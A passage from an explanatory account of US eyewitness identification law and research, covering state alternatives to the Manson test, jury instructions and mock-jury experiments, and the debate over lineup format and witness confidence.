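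Both state courts tried not to make the science of 2012 permanent in law. Rabner wrote that his list of factors was not "frozen in time", and Oregon's court left parties free to challenge the research it summarised. This was prudent, because researchers have since qualified the summary's claims about sequential lineups and certainty.

### How many states have left the Manson test

Alaska's Supreme Court adopted a procedure close to New Jersey's in *Young v. State* (2016). Connecticut's did the same in *State v. Harris* (2018), although it upheld Harris's conviction. Nine years earlier, it had found the research too unsettled to justify a change. Both courts relied on their state constitutions, as New Jersey's had.

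According to the Innocence Project's *New Jersey Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision Mandating Major Changes*, 48 of the 50 states had fully adopted the Manson test before *Henderson*. New York and Massachusetts already excluded identifications from unnecessarily suggestive police procedures, even if they seemed reliable. New Mexico adopted a similar rule in 2020. Utah now relies mainly on a rule of evidence written for eyewitnesses. Counting New Jersey, Oregon, Alaska and Connecticut, eight states now use a test substantially different from Manson.

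The number of states that have left the 1977 test depends on how much change counts as leaving. Kansas and Hawaii, for example, have changed the test's factors but kept its basic structure. Wisconsin's Supreme Court restricted showups in 2005 but overruled that decision in 2019. Even if all three states are counted as having left, a large majority of states still use something close to the 1977 test.

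### First identifications in the courtroom

A witness who has never picked the defendant from a lineup may still identify him at trial, which amounts to a showup. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded in *Perry* that every courtroom identification involves suggestion, but treated this as a reason not to require screening.

Massachusetts's highest court drew the opposite conclusion in *Commonwealth v. Crayton* (2014), holding that a witness may identify the defendant for the first time in court only if there is "good reason". A witness who knew the defendant before the crime would qualify, because pointing to him only confirms whom she means. In *Commonwealth v. Collins*, decided the same day, the court applied the rule to witnesses who had taken part in an earlier identification procedure without clearly identifying the defendant.

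Connecticut followed in *State v. Dickson* (2016). When the culprit's identity is in dispute, prosecutors must get the judge's permission before a witness identifies the defendant for the first time in court. If the judge refuses, prosecutors can ask for a fair lineup instead, and a witness who fails to pick the defendant from it can't identify him at trial.

Jurors can't tell whether a witness in court recognises the defendant's face or has worked out where he is sitting, even though they see the suggestion for themselves. Defenders of courtroom identifications can point out that jurors don't see any suggestion that occurs with a photo array at a police station. The restriction also does little harm to the prosecution's case if the witness has a good memory, because the police can test it with a lineup before the trial.

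Oregon has been more permissive. Willamette Law Online's *State v. Hickman* (2013) describes a murder trial in which two witnesses identified the defendant as the gunman, though neither had identified anyone from a lineup or photograph. One had recognised him in the hallway outside the courtroom. The state's Court of Appeals overturned the conviction, but its Supreme Court reinstated it. Writing for the Supreme Court in *State v. Hickman* (2014), Justice Brewer held that the trial judge had properly admitted one of the identifications and that any error in admitting the other was harmless.

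In 2023, New Jersey adopted the "good reason" rule for first-time identifications in court. The next year, in *State v. Washington*, it extended *Henderson* to prosecutors' trial preparation sessions with witnesses. If a witness hasn't yet identified the defendant, prosecutors must use a proper identification procedure. If she has, they shouldn't show her the defendant's picture again without good reason, and they must record and disclose what they showed her.

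This rule addresses a problem that double-blind administration can't prevent. A witness may choose hesitantly in a fair lineup, see the same photograph again while preparing to testify, and be much more certain in court. Hilde's case shows how serious this can be when nobody tells the defence.

### How often judges suppress identifications

No national count of suppressed identifications exists, and New Jersey's figures are incomplete. Its trial courts held roughly 200 hearings on identifications in 2009. Nobody knows how many ended in suppression, though the state conceded that suppression was uncommon. Rabner found only one published decision since 1977 in which the state's intermediate appeals court had overturned a conviction because the trial judge should have suppressed an identification, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

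Appeals do not reflect every case. If a judge suppresses the main identification, prosecutors may drop the case, leaving no conviction to appeal. They may also decide not to use an identification they expect a judge to suppress. Still, the figures fit both state courts' prediction that judges would continue to admit the great majority of identifications under the new tests.

Any effect of the tests may therefore be mostly on the police. The Innocence Project's *Eyewitness Identification Reform in Oregon* reports that police agencies there adopted blind administration, proper fillers and confidence statements in response to *Lawson*. It gives no figures for how many agencies did so or how consistently officers follow the rules.

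### A 1975 conviction in Alabama

Memory research can also reopen an old case in a state that hasn't changed its test. In November 1974 a Black man with a gun forced a white woman into her car in a dimly lit car park in Fairfield, Alabama, drove for almost an hour and raped her. A jury convicted Ervin Harris in 1975. According to the Innocence Project's *After 42 Years in Prison, Ervin Harris Is Exonerated* (2026), the woman's identification was the only evidence against him. He left prison on parole in 2017.

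On 19 June 2026 Judge David Carpenter vacated the conviction because he found the identification unreliable. He cited decades of research that wasn't available at the trial. The risk factors in the case included extreme stress, a weapon, cross-racial identification, and suggestive lineups run by officers who knew who the suspect was.

The court reasoned only that one identification made under these conditions isn't enough to support a conviction. The conditions can't prove that the woman was wrong, just as Womble's drug use didn't prove that he was.

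Few prisoners could get as far as Harris did. New Jersey's court had refused to apply *Henderson* to past convictions, partly because so many of them depended on eyewitnesses whose memories had since faded. Harris had help from the local district attorney's office, whose conviction integrity unit spent eight years reinvestigating the case with his lawyers. He was 71 when the Innocence Project announced the result.

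## Jury instructions and whether they help, 1972–2026

New Jersey's Supreme Court expected judges to keep admitting most identifications after *Henderson*, so it relied on jury instructions to help jurors tell good identifications from bad ones. An instruction does this if it makes jurors more sensitive, which means it widens the gap between their conviction rates on strong and weak identifications. It may instead make them more sceptical, so that they convict less often on both. Suppose mock jurors convict in 60% of strong cases and 40% of weak ones. An instruction that changes these rates to 60% and 20% makes jurors more sensitive, while one that changes them to 40% and 20% only makes them more sceptical. Scepticism protects some innocent defendants, but it also leads jurors to acquit guilty ones whom a good witness has identified.

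### The Telfaire instruction

The most widely used American instruction on eyewitness identification comes from *United States v. Telfaire* (1972), a robbery case in Washington, DC. The victim said that a man had taken money from him on the poorly lit third floor of a hotel. He took about half an hour to walk two blocks and find a policeman, then returned with two officers and immediately picked out Melvin Telfaire in the lobby. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction, although the trial judge had given no special instruction on identification, and provided a model instruction for future cases. It tells jurors to consider the distance, the light, the length of the observation and the time that passed before the identification. It also tells them to examine an identification "with great care" if the way the police presented the defendant may have influenced it.

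The model also lets jurors consider "the strength of the identification", which they could easily take to mean the witness's certainty. By trial, that certainty may come from a detective's praise, so the instruction has the same flaw as the certainty factor in the Manson test. In *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, Leverick also reports the criticism that the model lists factors without explaining how they affect reliability.

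The Fourth Circuit adopted the same approach in *United States of America v. Albert Junior Holley* (1974), and judges in that circuit must still generally give the instruction when an eyewitness is the only evidence against the defendant. But in the early 1980s, most jurisdictions refused to require such instructions or even to allow them, according to the law review article *Eyewitness Identification Testimony*. By then, English judges had been giving the *Turnbull* warning for several years.

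### Research in the judge's own words

In July 2012 New Jersey issued jury instructions that explain the research. They say that memory is not like a video recording and describe the three stages of remembering. They then explain individual factors, including lineups that were not run double-blind and a visible weapon, which can draw a witness's attention away from the face, especially in a short crime. They also say that some research has found highly confident witnesses more likely to be right, but that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

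Massachusetts followed in 2015, when its Supreme Judicial Court decided *Commonwealth vs. Jeremy D. Gomes*. Gomes had asked for an instruction on the science, but the court upheld his convictions because his lawyer had offered no expert or published research to support it. The court still drafted an instruction so that future juries would hear the principles scientists generally accept. The Boston Bar Association's *Aligning Science and Law in the Realm of Eyewitness Identification Evidence* quotes Chief Justice Ralph Gants's justification, a "near consensus in the relevant scientific community". He needed a high standard because jurors may reject an expert's testimony but generally must accept a judge's statement of the law. If the science changes, jurors will keep hearing the old instruction until the court rewrites it. Massachusetts has revised its instruction twice, in November 2015 and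 February 2026.

### When the witness and the defendant are of different races

Chief Judge David Bazelon wanted the *Telfaire* model instruction to also say that many people find it harder to identify members of another race, and that jurors could consider this if it matched their own experience. His colleague Harold Leventhal replied that the data were too limited. In one study, Black participants had apparently recognised white faces better than Black ones. Leventhal suggested that judges, lawyers and social scientists investigate the question together, outside any particular case. New Jersey's special master and a Massachusetts study group eventually did something similar for eyewitness evidence as a whole.

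The evidence on cross-race identification improved in the meantime. The notes to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Model Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification* (2026) cite a 2001 analysis that combined the results of 39 articles. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was of another race.

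New Jersey first required a cross-racial instruction in *State v. Cromedy* (1999). Almost eight months after she was raped, a white student saw McKinley Cromedy, a Black man, in the street and identified him as the rapist. The trial judge refused to give jurors a cross-racial instruction, and the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. DNA cleared Cromedy later that year. The court at first required the instruction only where the identification was critical and other evidence didn't support it, but *Henderson* extended it to every trial in which a cross-racial identification is at issue.

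New York's highest court adopted a similar rule in *People v. Boone* (2017). Judges must give the instruction on cross-racial identification on request if the identification is in dispute and the witness and defendant appear to be of different races. The defendant doesn't have to call an expert first, so defendants who can't afford one can still get the instruction. In Massachusetts, judges give it unless all parties agree that the identification was not cross-racial.

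### California removes certainty from the list

California's standard instruction listed questions for jurors to consider, including "How certain was the witness when he or she made an identification?" Charles Rudd challenged this question after a jury convicted him almost entirely on the testimony of one witness who was certain. She had first picked his photograph while being treated in hospital, and a detective had later shown it to her again. She admitted that she couldn't see Rudd when she identified him in court, and said it was "logical" that the culprit would be there.

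Justice Groban wrote for a unanimous court in *People v. Lemcke* (2021) that the instruction to consider a witness's certainty hadn't made the trial unfair. The instruction didn't tell jurors that certainty equals accuracy, and the defense expert had explained why it often doesn't. But the court told trial judges to omit the certainty question unless the defendant asked for it. Most of the other listed factors have a simple relation to accuracy (a witness with a better view is more likely to be right), so jurors might assume that certainty does too.

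In *McDonald* (1984), the California Supreme Court cited research against relying on a witness's certainty, but it then spent three decades approving instructions that told jurors to consider it. A state commission recommended a review in 2008, and Georgia and Kansas dropped certainty from their instructions before California changed its own. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 315. Eyewitness Identification* (2024) contains the replacement instruction from March 2022. It restores the question about certainty but warns that certainty may not be a reliable sign of accuracy. It also directs jurors to ask whether the witness was certain at the first identification, and whether the police or later information made her more confident. Judges don't give the warning if a witness has expressed doubt, since it might lead jurors to disregard that doubt.

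### Experiments with strong and weak cases

Researchers measure sensitivity by showing mock jurors versions of a trial that differ only in the quality of the identification. Edith Greene used a filmed trial about a customer blinded by a bottle thrown in a bar. The witness had a clear view in a well-lit bar in the strong version, and a partly blocked view in a dim bar in the weak one. Some of the jurors heard the *Telfaire* instruction.

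Pawlenko and colleagues gave 293 students a written summary of a murder trial. Some first saw 24 slides that explained how to assess the police interviews, the identification procedure and the conditions during the crime.

Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the state's 2012 charge on 335 people recruited online. They watched a trial of about 35 minutes in which a man was accused of robbing and killing a petrol station cashier. In the version with strong identification evidence, an officer who didn't know which man was the suspect warned the witness that the culprit might be absent, then showed her eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, showed her five photographs without the warning, and confirmed her choice afterwards. The judge then read either New Jersey's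 charge or a much less detailed instruction from Florida.

| Experiment and instruction | Guilty verdicts, weak case | Guilty verdicts, strong case | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greene: no special instruction | 3% | 41% | 38 points |
| Greene: *Telfaire* | 3% | 7% | 4 points |
| Pawlenko: standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 |
| Pawlenko: slides | 16% | 55% | 39 points |
| Papailiou: Florida instruction | 23% | 26% | 3 points |
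| Papailiou: New Jersey charge | 9% | 12% | 3 points |

The *Telfaire* instruction may have worked better in Greene's study than her result suggests. It removed almost all the difference between the strong and weak cases, but Leverick points out that even the strong witness said only that the defendant "might have" thrown the bottle, and there was no other evidence against him. A jury should acquit on such evidence, so the instruction may have corrected a 41% conviction rate that was too high.

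Leverick finds similar problems in other experiments that scholars cite against instructions. In one, the witness saw a burglar for about twenty seconds and the defendant had an alibi, so doubt was reasonable in the "good" version too. In another, 27 of the 30 mock juries acquitted, which left little room for an instruction to change anything. In a third, *Telfaire* increased sensitivity slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Most of the participants were students, and few of the experiments included deliberation. Several also tested only *Telfaire*, which is vague, so their results are poor evidence about whether a clear instruction would work.

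Papailiou and colleagues avoided some of these weaknesses. Their jurors were adults who heard New Jersey's actual wording, and the two versions differed on points the charge specifically addresses, such as the minimum of six photographs. The charge cut convictions by more than half but did not change the gap between the two versions.

They suggest several explanations. The charge took about fifteen minutes to read, three times as long as Florida's, and filled a large part of a short trial. It might make less impression in a trial with 25 hours of evidence. Jurors may also have taken the long warning as a hint that the judge distrusted this witness. Another likely reason is that the strong and weak versions differed only in what the police did. Much of the charge concerns matters such as stress and weapons, which were the same in both versions, so it gave jurors reasons to doubt the witness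 even when the police had done everything right.

The experiment had only about eighty people in each group, so it could have missed a useful improvement. By a rough calculation, the charge could have widened the gap by ten points without producing a statistically significant result. But *Henderson Instructions* reports a similar finding from an experiment with 468 adults that varied both police procedures and viewing conditions. The charge changed how jurors perceived the identification and made them more sceptical overall, but it didn't make their verdicts more sensitive to those differences. Bergold, Jones and Penrod likewise found that mock jurors could tell that a showup was unreliable but didn't use this in their verdicts. Jurors may therefore have less trouble understanding the advice than deciding how much doubt it should create.

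### Earlier, shorter and with reasons

Pawlenko's slides are the main evidence that teaching can work. The student mock jurors saw them before the trial evidence, so they knew what to look for, and the slides seemed to come from the researchers. Papailiou and colleagues suspect that jurors would have read more into the same slides if a judge had shown them. No one has separated the effects of the timing, the source and the visual format. The students also read a short summary, which is easier to check against a list of factors than days of testimony. Massachusetts already recommends that judges give an instruction at the start of a trial or when the witness testifies, in addition to the one at the end.

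Other researchers have tried to teach jurors a single point, that a witness's confidence at the lineup is better evidence than her confidence in court. In *Keep it simple*, Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues (2023) showed people photo arrays along with statements of how confident the witness was. Participants thought the suspect more likely to be guilty when the witness expressed high confidence, whether immediately or much later in court. Part of the New Jersey charge reduced the influence of courtroom confidence, and simple directions from an expert reduced it more. The dissertation *Improving Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Confidence Inflation Using a Visual Aid* reports some success with a picture and a short text making the same point. These participants assessed only one kind of evidence, so the results may not apply to a whole trial.

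*Sensitizing Jurors to Eyewitness Confidence Using “Reason-Based” Judicial Instructions* (Garrett, Crozier and colleagues, 2023) tested an instruction in which the judge briefly explains why jurors should discount a witness's confidence in court. The Massachusetts court relied on this work in 2026 when it made its instructions shorter and plainer and gave more reasons for them. Jurors now hear, for instance, that an in-court identification is always suggestive "because the witness obviously can see who is on trial". The court acknowledges in a note that it has found no research suggesting that the new wording will stop jurors from relying too much on confidence.

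### Experts and cross-examination

Some courts have preferred expert witnesses because they consider instructions less effective. But expert testimony often has the same unwanted effect, making jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in general without making them more sensitive to the quality of the evidence. Wise and colleagues cite a review of studies from before 1995 in which expert testimony increased scepticism in ten of twelve studies. Of the eight studies that allowed a test of sensitivity, only two found an increase. This partly supports McCloskey and Egeth's old warning that experts might do harm.

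The effect of expert testimony may depend on who calls the expert. In one experiment that Papailiou and colleagues describe, an expert called by one side made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the eyewitness evidence, whereas one appointed by the court made them only more sceptical. The proposed explanation is that people check a partisan's claims against the facts but accept a neutral authority's warning wholesale. If so, a judge's authority could make it harder for her to teach jurors to tell strong eyewitness evidence from weak.

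Cross-examination seems to do little to help jurors tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, judging by the experiment that the Oregon court cited in *Lawson*. Leverick cites evidence from real trials in Brandon Garrett's study of DNA exonerations. In 34 of 161 cases with a mistaken witness, the witness admitted at trial that she had earlier been unsure. The study includes only convictions, so it can't measure how often cross-examination fails, but it shows that jurors can hear about a witness's early doubts and still trust her later certainty.

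### A warning in place of exclusion

Jury instructions make it easier for judges to admit a weak identification, because they can warn the jury about it and leave the decision to them. An appeals court can then cite the warning as a protection. The majority in *Perry* reasoned similarly when it listed jury instructions among the reasons judges needn't screen every suggestive identification. But the warning does little for the defendant if it doesn't help jurors recognise a bad identification. Garrett (2020), in *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, concludes that even the best instructions may confuse jurors, and would rather prohibit courtroom identifications and have witnesses describe only what they saw at the scene and at the lineup.

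Leverick agrees that instructions aren't a complete solution, but thinks scholars have dismissed them on poor evidence. She argues that they can help if they are easy to understand, match the science and reach jurors in writing. They also protect defendants who can't pay for an expert, and they don't stop a judge from excluding evidence. The Massachusetts court says its instructions leave judges responsible for deciding whether jurors should hear about a witness's confidence.

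An instruction that only makes jurors more sceptical may still be worth having in some cases. In the New Jersey experiment, convictions fell by 14 per 100 trials in both the weak and strong versions of the case. Suppose that half of the defendants in weak cases are innocent, but only a tenth of those in strong cases. If the fall affects guilty and innocent defendants equally, the instruction leads to the acquittal of seven innocent and seven guilty people per 100 weak cases. Per 100 strong cases, it leads to the acquittal of about one innocent person and thirteen guilty ones.

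Papailiou and colleagues suggest that judges could omit the warnings about lineups when the police followed the best procedures. Judges would have to decide which lineups qualify, and surveys show that many judges know little about eyewitness memory. But checking whether the officer running the lineup knew who the suspect was is much easier than assessing a witness's memory. The police would also have a new reason to run lineups properly, since a good one would spare the prosecution a long warning about its main witness.

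## Researchers revise their advice on confidence and lineup format, 2012–2026

While judges were writing eyewitness research into jury instructions, psychologists were changing their minds about two pieces of advice based on it. Many had told courts that a witness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and had told police to show lineup faces one at a time. Both depended partly on how researchers had measured accuracy.

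### Separating memory from willingness to choose

For years researchers compared lineups by dividing the rate at which witnesses picked the culprit by the rate at which they picked an innocent suspect, and took a higher ratio to mean a better lineup. But the ratio can also rise when witnesses become more reluctant to choose, even if their memory is no better.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study recognition, explains why. It assumes that each face feels more or less familiar to the witness, and measures that familiarity on a numerical scale. Innocent people's faces average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so some feel familiar by chance. The culprit's face averages higher. The distance between the two averages, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures discriminability, or how well witnesses can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. A witness picks someone only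 if that person's face feels familiar enough to pass some threshold, and the height of that threshold is her response bias.

If each suspect pick is a simple yes-or-no decision, then

d′ = z(rate of picking culprits) − z(rate of picking innocent suspects)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. That position is 0 for a rate of 50% and negative for lower rates. Two hypothetical groups of witnesses show how the ratio can mislead.

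| | Willing to choose | Reluctant to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of picking culprits | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Rate of picking innocent suspects | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Ratio | 6 | 8 |
| d′ | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 | −0.05 + 1.55 = 1.50 |

The reluctant witnesses have the better ratio of correct to mistaken identifications, but their memories are no better. A police department could get the same result by telling witnesses to choose only if they are very sure. For every 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, this instruction would prevent four mistaken identifications but lose 12 correct ones. The ratio doesn't measure whether preventing those mistakes is worth losing the correct identifications.

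A single pair of rates reflects only one threshold, so researchers now often use witnesses' confidence to compare lineups at several thresholds. They first count only the most confident picks, then add the less confident ones. This method is called receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. Wixted and Mickes give figures from a large online study they reanalysed, in which Ayala, Smith and Wells showed each of 6,230 people a six-person lineup. The rates for innocent suspects are the rates of all picks from lineups without the culprit, divided by six.

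| Picks counted | Simultaneous: culprit | Simultaneous: innocent suspect | Sequential: culprit | Sequential: innocent suspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence only | 29.8% | 0.7% | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| High and medium | 45.5% | 2.1% | 40.4% | 3.0% |
| All | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.8% | 7.0% |

In the simultaneous lineups, the ratio of correct to mistaken picks is more than 40 for high-confidence picks and less than 10 for all picks, even though the witnesses and photographs are the same. At every confidence threshold, however, people who saw the faces together picked more culprits, and no more innocent suspects, than people who saw them one at a time.

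### Sequential lineups measured again

In 2012, Mickes, Flowe and Wixted published the first comparison of simultaneous and sequential lineups by ROC analysis. They unexpectedly found that witnesses were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones in simultaneous lineups. Some later experiments found no difference, but according to Wixted and Mickes, every significant difference has favoured simultaneous lineups. Wells and others urged caution about ROC analysis. However, *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) describes work showing that ROC analysis agrees with other common measures when the procedures being compared produce similar rates of mistaken picks, as they did in the Ayala experiment.

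Response bias doesn't fully explain why the older research favoured sequential lineups. In the combined analysis that had worried the police, sequential lineups reduced correct identifications from 50% to 35% and identifications of innocent suspects from 27% to 9%. These figures give a d′ of about 0.6 for simultaneous lineups and 1.0 for sequential ones, so the sequential format looks better even by the newer measure. The 1985 experiment that introduced it gives a similar result. But 27% is too high for a fair six-person lineup, where no more than about 17% of witnesses would pick an innocent suspect even if everybody chose someone. The innocent suspects in many of those experiments must have stood out. Sequential lineups may help when one face is an obvious best match, but the police can avoid that problem by choosing better fillers.

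The Houston field study tested simultaneous and sequential lineups with 348 witnesses to real robberies. Most of the robbers had a weapon, and most identifications were cross-racial. Officers ran the lineups blind, and witnesses who chose somebody described their choice as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative". Witnesses picked the suspect in 36% of the simultaneous lineups and a filler in 26%. In the sequential lineups, they picked the suspect in 29% and a filler in 35%. In the earlier four-city trial, sequential lineups had produced fewer filler picks than simultaneous ones.

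Wixted and his colleagues estimated d′ at 2.93 for Houston's simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for its sequential ones, a statistically significant difference. As in any field trial, they didn't know which suspects were guilty, so they inferred accuracy from the pattern of picks. In a fair lineup, witnesses pick an innocent suspect as often as any one filler, and with the same confidence. If they pick suspects more often and more confidently than that, the excess must come from guilty suspects. Researchers can use this pattern in a statistical model to estimate how many suspects are guilty and how well witnesses recognise them.

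In 2025 Wixted and Mickes tested the method on the Ayala data by withholding from the model which lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated that 45% of the simultaneous lineups and 60% of the sequential ones did; the true figures were 50% and 61%. It again gave simultaneous lineups the higher d′. This is good evidence that the method works for fair lineups, but the experiment can't show that Houston's lineups were fair. The version of the model that allowed for bias supports that assumption, and so does the finding that people given only the witnesses' descriptions did no better than chance at picking out the suspects. The size of the difference between the formats in Houston is less certain, because it depends heavily on 49 "positive" identifications of suspects from simultaneous lineups and 22 from sequential ones.

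Wixted and Mickes proposed that seeing the faces together helps a witness because comparing them shows her which features to ignore. If all six men have short dark hair and a beard, those features can't identify the culprit, so she can concentrate on the eyes or the jaw. This theory contradicts the original case for sequential lineups, since Wells had worried that witnesses would compare the faces and choose the closest match. Colloff and Wixted tested the theory by showing people a suspect's face beside other faces while asking only about the suspect. Participants' confident identifications were more accurate than when they saw the suspect alone.

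The Ayala experiment is particularly persuasive because Gary Wells, who helped invent the sequential lineup, co-wrote it. Even so, Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* quotes Travis Seale-Carlisle, who worked on the recent survey of experts, as saying the field is divided over the format. In 2001 most experts favoured sequential lineups. The evidence now gives police departments little reason to switch to them, though the advantage of simultaneous lineups is modest compared with the harm an unfair lineup can do.

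### What the National Research Council endorsed

The National Research Council's committee considered this dispute in 2014. It accepted that police should prefer whichever procedure gives better discriminability, and regarded ROC analysis as an improvement on a single ratio, though not a complete solution. But it endorsed neither format, and advised caution about changing existing procedures until clear evidence showed that a change would help.

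The committee was more definite about other reforms, recommending double-blind administration, standard instructions for witnesses, training for officers, video recording and a written record of the witness's confidence. It thought confidence at the first identification might be a better guide to accuracy than confidence at trial, but warned that the strength of the link between confidence and accuracy varied with the circumstances. This departed cautiously from what psychologists had been telling courts.

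### Why researchers once dismissed confidence

The earlier view rested largely on low correlations between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy. In 1996 Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out that confidence can be useful even when the correlation is low. Suppose 100 witnesses identify someone, and 10 are certain while the other 90 are fairly sure. If all 10 of the certain witnesses and 63 of the others are right, the correlation is only about 0.2.

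Researchers also used to count filler picks as errors when they measured how accurate confident witnesses were. That makes sense as a test of memory, but the police already know that a filler is innocent. A court needs to know how often a suspect picked by a confident witness is guilty. In the Ayala experiment's simultaneous lineups, 86% of all high-confidence picks were correct, compared with 98% of high-confidence picks of suspects.

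The 98% figure also assumes that half of the suspects are guilty. The same data give very different results if the police are less careful about whom they suspect.

| Witness's confidence | Suspect picks that are correct if 50% of suspects are guilty | If 35% are guilty | If 10% are guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| Medium | 92% | 85% | 55% |
| Low | 80% | 68% | 31% |

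More confident picks are more accurate in every column, but even a confident pick is wrong about one time in six if only a tenth of suspects are guilty. The middle column uses the model's estimate of the share of suspects in Houston who were guilty.

Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that highly confident identifications are very accurate, but only under what they called pristine conditions. The lineup must be fair and contain only one suspect. The officer running it must not know who the suspect is and must give neutral instructions. The witness must state her confidence immediately, and the lineup must be the first test of her memory for that suspect, before anybody has contaminated that memory. In the experiments Wixted and Wells examined, high-confidence identifications under these conditions were usually at least 95% accurate. They regarded low confidence as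 a warning sign under any conditions.

According to Science Focus, 90% of experts in a recent survey agreed that a witness's confidence can be informative if police follow best practice and record it immediately. They also agreed that a confident identification in court is unreliable.

The new research gives little support to the certainty factor in the Manson test. It supports trusting a witness's confidence when the police avoided unnecessarily suggestive procedures, but a judge reaches the certainty factor only after finding that the police used one. The research does show that some older warnings are too broad, such as the statement in New Jersey's jury instructions that confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy.

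### First tests in exoneration cases

Wixted and his colleagues looked for support in the records of wrongful convictions. Brandon Garrett's study covered the first 250 DNA exonerations, and he obtained trial records for 161 of the 190 that involved a mistaken witness. Virtually all of these witnesses were highly confident in court. In 91 of the 161 cases, however, the trial record revealed at least one earlier problem:

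- In 34, the witness had been unsure at first.
- In 64, the witness had picked somebody else or nobody.
- In 15, the witness had said that she never saw the culprit's face.

Some cases had more than one problem. According to Science Focus, the same research provided information about initial confidence in 92 cases, and none of those witnesses was confident at first. Wixted drew a similar conclusion from the records when he testified at a New York trial in 2019.

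Garrett himself rejects this reading. In *Convicting with confidence*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) point out that the records contain what witnesses said at trial about identifications made long before, and people may misremember how sure they were. Police had recorded the whole procedure in only four of the 161 cases. The argument is also circular, because the 91 cases were grouped together for having a problem such as doubt or a failure to pick the defendant. That group could not include a confident first identification with no other problem, but the other 70 cases may include many.

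A larger analysis that Wixted published in 2025 is more useful because it did find confident errors. Science Focus reports that his team examined over 900 exonerations involving a mistaken witness and found reports of the first identification in 208. In 18 of these, the witness had confidently picked the innocent suspect. In the other 190, the witness had hesitated, chosen a filler or said that the culprit wasn't there.

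Like the exonerations as a whole, these cases can't show how often confident witnesses are wrong, because they leave out every confident witness who was right. They also may not represent other wrongful convictions. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* reports that by May 2025 the US National Registry of Exonerations listed 995 cases with a mistaken witness, so most had no usable report of a first test. Defence lawyers have good reason to bring out early hesitation, so it is more likely than early confidence to appear in the records.

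The cases do support the more modest conclusion that jurors should hear about the first test, whatever the general error rate is. In 190 of them, that test gave the police weak evidence against the defendant or some evidence in his favour, and a court convicted him anyway. Wixted told Science Focus that he had counted five exonerations in which a weak or negative first identification helped to overturn the conviction.

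### Contamination before the first lineup

Elizabeth Loftus, a co-author of *Convicting with confidence*, thinks Wixted overstates how accurate memory is. She and her colleagues accept that initial confidence can be informative, but they object to treating it as more important than everything else in a case, as they say Wixted did in his 2019 testimony. Wixted and Mickes have since written that it would be wrong to read their message as "confidence trumps all".

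A more serious problem is that a witness's memory may change before the police test it. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and then sees a newspaper photograph of an arrested man. The clerk is convinced that this is his attacker and takes the newspaper to the police, who put the man in a lineup. The clerk identifies him with high confidence. Even if the lineup is fair and the officer does not know who the suspect is, the clerk could be recognising the photograph.

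Berkowitz and colleagues also examined 703 exonerations involving a mistaken witness. In 321 of them, the innocent person first became a suspect because of something an eyewitness remembered, such as a description, a familiar face or a chance sighting in the street. In some of these cases, the witness had in effect identified the suspect before the police arranged any test.

Wixted can reply that his claim covers only uncontaminated memories, and the clerk's memory was contaminated. But that limit makes the claim harder to use in court. Although a judge can check from a recording whether the officer gave neutral instructions, there may be no way to check whether the witness saw the suspect's picture on a friend's phone, particularly if she has forgotten seeing it.

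The two sides agree that police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett jointly made this recommendation in 2021, and the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes it. The first test can make a suspect's face familiar, which may be why the witnesses in the *Foster* and Cotton cases became more certain.

### Poor views and young witnesses

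Wixted and Wells also expected confident witnesses to remain accurate when the lighting was bad or the culprit was far away. The theory is that people know when they had a poor view, so they need a stronger feeling of familiarity before they say they are sure. Poor conditions should then make confident witnesses rarer without making them much less accurate.

The Ayala experiment largely supports this. At a simulated distance of 10 feet, 33% of participants confidently identified a suspect, compared with under 3% at 210 feet. Accuracy among confident participants was still 89% at 210 feet. But in a 2020 experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, accuracy at high confidence fell from about 97% at 3 metres to 63% at 20 metres, where people could barely tell the culprit from anyone else.

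Wixted and Mickes reply that only 19 of the 1,194 people tested at 20 metres confidently identified a suspect, so a few careless participants could have distorted the result. They are right that the 63% figure is imprecise. But the rarity of such witnesses is less reassuring in court, because the jury hears only from the witness who was confident. If she had a very poor view, the jury needs to know how accurate confident witnesses with a similar view are, even if there are few of them.

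To make the experience more realistic, Moore and colleagues gave 1,055 people virtual-reality headsets showing a 360-degree film of a park. A woman greeted the viewer and sat down on a bench, where two men grabbed her shopping bags and ran off. The thieves' faces were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then viewed two lineups, one with a thief and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point emoji scale. Research assistants who hadn't seen the film ran the lineups.

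Memory was poor in every group. Participants picked the thief from only 12% to 24% of the lineups that contained him, and d′ ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. When children were most confident, their picks of suspects were about 56% accurate, little better than chance, compared with about 70% for those aged nine to thirteen.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a confident young child is right, but weaker evidence about adults. Only 213 of the participants were adults, and their eight picks at the highest confidence level were all of fillers, so Moore and colleagues had no suspect picks whose accuracy they could calculate. Wixted's theory also predicts this scarcity of confident adults when memory is very weak. Even for children, the 56% figure is based on only 22 correct identifications. In a 2021 study with good viewing conditions, children's accuracy at high confidence was much higher,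 ranging from 87% for ages four to six to 97% for ages ten and over.

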